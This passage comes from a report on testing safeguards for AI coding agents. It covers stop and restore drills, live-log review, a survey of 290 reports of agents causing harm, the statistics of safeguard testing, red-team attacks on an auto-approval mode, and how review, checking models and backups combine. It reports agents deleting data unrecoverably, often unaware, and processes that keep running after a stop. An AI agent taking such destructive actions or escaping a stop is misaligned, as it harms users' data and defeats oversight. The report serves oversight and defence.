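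The full version also ran at about one seventh of the speed of the simplest one. People may switch off a safeguard that slows their work this much, so an operator should measure a safeguard's speed at the busiest expected load. The full version marked an action as finished only after saving evidence of it, so when Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

### Timing a stop and a restore

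In a stop drill, the operator gives an agent a harmless task that leaves a visible trail, such as adding one row per second to a test table. The agent should also start a background script, a sub-agent and a scheduled job, since incomplete stops tend to miss these. A person who doesn't know when the drill will happen then has to notice a planted problem and stop the agent. The operator records when the problem began, when the person reacted and when the last row appeared. The last row is better evidence of a stop than the message on the screen, because a harness can show an agent as stopped while a script is still running.

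The average stopping time can hide a slow stop. If an operator runs 59 independent drills and every stop takes less than ten seconds, there is 95% confidence that at least 95% of stops under the same conditions will too, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. The drills should cover busy periods and different people, because the result applies only to the conditions tested.

A full restore drill begins with a deliberately damaged copy of the system and ends when the people who use the data confirm that it is right. The staff should work only with the instructions, passwords and machines that they would have in an accident. They should also restore the full amount of data. GitLab's copying took 18 hours, but a test with 1% of the data would have taken about 11 minutes at the same speed and raised no concern.

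### Reviewing live logs

Drills cover only the accidents someone thought of, so operators also need to review what agents do in ordinary work. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automatic monitoring that can halt an agent or alert a person, but warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm people or miss critical failures. Someone has to check the monitor's decisions against the logs to find out whether it alerts too often or misses failures.

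A count of blocked actions shows that a safeguard triggers, but not how well it separates dangerous actions from harmless ones. Anthropic reports that auto mode has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, since mid-May, and calls this evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But the blocked actions could have been harmless, and the count doesn't include dangerous actions that auto mode allowed.

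To estimate how many harmful sessions were missed, a company needs to review a random sample of the sessions that nobody flagged. Suppose there are 100,000 of these, and reviewers find no serious harm in 500 chosen at random. The true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 600 sessions.

Reviewers can also misread a log. Wang and colleagues, who traced the original errors in failed runs, scanned a public collection that included 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labels attributed 21 of the failures to a different agent. A log should therefore record which program produced each entry.

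Language models can read far more logs than people can, but someone needs to check the models' findings too. In 88 runs that people had already labelled, the model used by Wang and colleagues placed the original error within one step of the human label 59% of the time. Some of the disagreement arises because the model was looking for the original error and the people had marked the decisive one, which may come later.

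### The survey of 290 misuse reports

Public reports are another source of evidence about real accidents. The largest collection, by Zhong and colleagues, contains 290 reports covering 13 agent products. Of these, 205 came from GitHub's public pages for reporting software problems, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

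The collection contains 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The researchers analysed the consequences of the 207 reports in the first two groups. Among reports that recorded whether the agent was aware of the harm, 68% said it was unaware. Among those that recorded how hard the harm was to repair, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort, and 31% were easy to repair.

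Human approval was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, including six that involved both. The harness was a factor in 218 reports and the model in 168. These numbers also overlap, because an accident often has several causes.

None of these figures is a failure rate. To calculate one, the researchers would need the number of sessions in which something went wrong and the total number of sessions:

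failure rate = harmful sessions / all sessions

The reports cover only some of the incidents and don't show how many sessions were run. For example, 97 reports concern Claude Code and 61 concern Codex. If Claude Code had run ten million sessions over the period covered and Codex two million, the rate of reports per session would be about three times higher for Codex. If the session numbers were reversed, the rate would be about eight times higher for Claude Code.

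The survey's 40% figure probably overstates how often harm is permanent, because people are more likely to write about a lost disk than about a file they restored in a minute. Harm that nobody noticed is mostly missing, which could bias the survey's percentages the other way. The survey is most useful for deciding what to test, because it shows which failures have happened.

### How many tests are enough

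A safeguard that passes every test may still fail later. If its failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A safeguard with a 1% failure rate therefore has a chance of 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, of passing 299 tests in a row. After 299 passes and no failures, an operator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

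A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how quickly the requirement grows:

| To show a failure rate below | Tests needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single failure in 299 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The operator should choose the number of tests in advance, because it isn't fair to keep testing until the results look better.

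Small tests give imprecise estimates. In the test of YoloFS, the file system that lets agents inspect and undo their changes, the agent reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks. That is 73%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 94%.

Larger tests narrow the interval, but only for the situation tested. The catch rate of 13.6% for the 1,053 testers has an interval of about 12% to 16%. That interval covers only chance variation in who took part, so the rate for developers working on their own projects could fall outside it. Kaur likewise argues that even a perfect score on a model test puts no limit on the failure rate in real use without some reason to think that the test cases resemble real use.

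An operator who retests after an update has to separate a real change from chance. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of *σ*, the number of runs needed to detect a change of *δ* is roughly

*n* = 2*σ*²(1.96 + 0.84)² / *δ*²

The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found a typical *σ* of 1.5 percentage points when the same agent repeated a benchmark. At that *σ*, detecting a two-point change takes about nine runs of each version, and a one-point change takes 36. With one run before the update and one after, an operator could reliably detect only changes of about six points or more.

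### When repeated tests are not independent

These calculations assume that each test adds new information. None of Trajectory Labs' 720 attacks on Claude models in auto mode succeeded, but these were ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. If all the attempts were independent, the success rate would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But if the model always responds to a given scenario in the same way, there are only 72 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 4.1%.

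The truth is probably in between. Kaur uses a standard correction for tests that come in groups:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of attempts, *m* is the number of attempts in each group, and *n*ₑ is the number of independent tests the *n* attempts are equivalent to. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if repeats of a scenario are no more alike than attempts at different scenarios, and 1 if repeats of a scenario always give the same result.

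| Correlation between repeats | Equivalent independent tests | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

The middle rows are approximate. When the correlation is large, Kaur recommends a model that includes it directly. The correlation cannot be estimated from these results alone, because every attempt failed.

The limits apply only to scenarios like those in the test. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who adapted to the current model might do better. Even if attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time, the rate without permission checks, 720 independent attempts would produce no successes about 52% of the time. For this reason, Kaur advises measuring a test against a system known to have the problem.

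Other studies show how much a result can depend on which units are counted as independent. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reran coding agents' solutions under restrictions and found no failures caused by the restrictions. For the solutions most at risk of such failures, the upper limit on the failure rate was 4.95% if each solution was counted as independent, and 11.29% if only the 25 underlying tasks were.

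Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two computers, but all of them came from 24 cases. In a follow-up test of lost replies, the full system did better in eight of the 12 cases and tied in the other four. If the trials are treated as independent, the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference in repeated actions is about 10⁻¹⁹. If cases are counted instead, it is 0.008, or about 0.10 after allowing for the number of comparisons. Xu offers this as an illustration, and the system's design makes a real effect very likely. Still, thousands of trials on a few cases are weak evidence about untested cases.

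### From harmful action to permanent loss

An operator can combine the results for each safeguard to estimate how much harm gets past all of them. Suppose agents attempt 100 harmful actions and the harness flags 90% of them for review. The reviewer is either a person, who catches 13.6% of the flagged actions, or a checking model, which catches 89%. Both rates are from the tester study. Of the harmful actions that go ahead, 60% are recoverable.

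| Stage | Person reviews | Model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions attempted | 100 | 100 |
| Raised for review | 90 | 90 |
| Caught | 12.2 | 80.1 |
| Go ahead | 87.8 | 19.9 |
| Permanent losses | 35.1 | 8.0 |

With *N* harmful actions, the calculation is

permanent losses = *N* · (1 − *g* · *d*) · (1 − *v*)

where *g* is the share raised for review, *d* is the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *v* is the share of the rest that is recoverable.

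All three inputs are assumptions about the operator's own system. The 90% is invented, the catch rates come from clearly dangerous commands, and the 60% matches the survey's reports, which don't describe typical accidents. If the checking model caught only 30%, about the rate Ji and colleagues found for the ambiguous actions the model evaluated, permanent losses would rise from 8 to about 29.

The catch rate matters most in this example, because replacing 13.6% with 89% prevents 27 losses. But the best next improvement depends on what is already in place:

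| Improvement | Losses with a person | Losses with a model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 8.0 |
| Raise 100% for review instead of 90% | 34.6 | 4.4 |
| Catch 10 percentage points more | 31.5 | 4.4 |
| Make 70% recoverable instead of 60% | 26.3 | 6.0 |

Having an inattentive person check more actions achieves almost nothing, so an operator who has to rely on such a person should improve the backups first. With a good checking model, half of the remaining losses come from the ten actions that never reach it, so getting those actions checked becomes as valuable as improving the model.

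### Shared causes of failure

The multiplication is right only if the actions that get past the reviewer are as recoverable as the others. They may be less recoverable, for instance if an agent mistakes production for a test system and so has no reason to take a snapshot. They may also be more recoverable, because reviewers tend to check deletions more carefully.

The possible error is large. If 40 of the 100 harmful actions are unrecoverable, the 19.9 that get past the checking model could include none of those 40 or be made up entirely of them, so permanent losses could range from 0 to about 20. With the person reviewing, the range is 28 to 40. The model would still allow fewer permanent losses than the person, but only if the catch rates apply to the operator's own agents.

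A single cause can also defeat every safeguard at once. Suppose five of the 100 actions use an access key that bypasses review and can also delete the backups, and all five cause permanent losses. If the original rates hold for the other 95, the total number of permanent losses with the checking model is 5 + 95 × 0.0796, or about 12.6, instead of 8. A perfect checking model would reduce the total only to 8.8. Limiting the key so that these five actions go through the same safeguards as the rest would reduce it to 8.0.

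Separate tests of the reviewer and the backups would not reveal such a key, because each would pass on its own. To find shared causes, an operator can list the passwords, machines, people and assumptions that each safeguard depends on and look for any that appear twice. At GitLab, staff had left disk snapshots off because they trusted the daily backups, so one false belief removed two safeguards. A drill that introduces one fault and traces its effects through to the restored data can reveal dependencies missing from the list.

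### A checklist for an assessor

Published results often leave out what an assessor needs. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about advanced models and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of tests. None described how far the tests depended on each other. An assessor should ask:

1. **What does the result cover?** It should name the safeguard, its version and settings, and whether the test measured triggering, timing or the final effect.
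2. **What counts as one test?** Ten attempts at one scenario are not ten scenarios. An expert who tries 100 attacks and adapts each to the last has run one campaign.
3. **What are the exact counts?** The result should include failures, missing results and the range of rates they are compatible with.
4. **How often did the safeguard stop acceptable work?** A low miss rate means little without the false-block rate.
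5. **Did the test fail when the safeguard was off?** If not, passing it is weak evidence.
6. **Who recorded what really happened?** The record should come from the affected system, not from the agent's own account.
7. **How closely did the test resemble real use?** The actions, people, data and workload should match the operator's own as far as possible.
8. **When did the operator last repeat it?** The date should be later than the last major update, and a named person should be responsible for the next test.
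9. **Which safeguards could fail together?** At least one drill should run from the original mistake to the restored data.
10. **Did the testers set the pass mark in advance?** Xu's original plan was on record before the fault tests began, which makes selective reporting harder.
11. **Who ran the test, and who paid?** Anthropic paid for both the tester study and the Trajectory Labs test, and had a product to launch.
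12. **Can outsiders repeat it?** Zhong and colleagues released the code of YoloFS. Xu built both the system and the service it was tested on, and did not publish the full study records with the paper, so outsiders cannot yet check those results in full.
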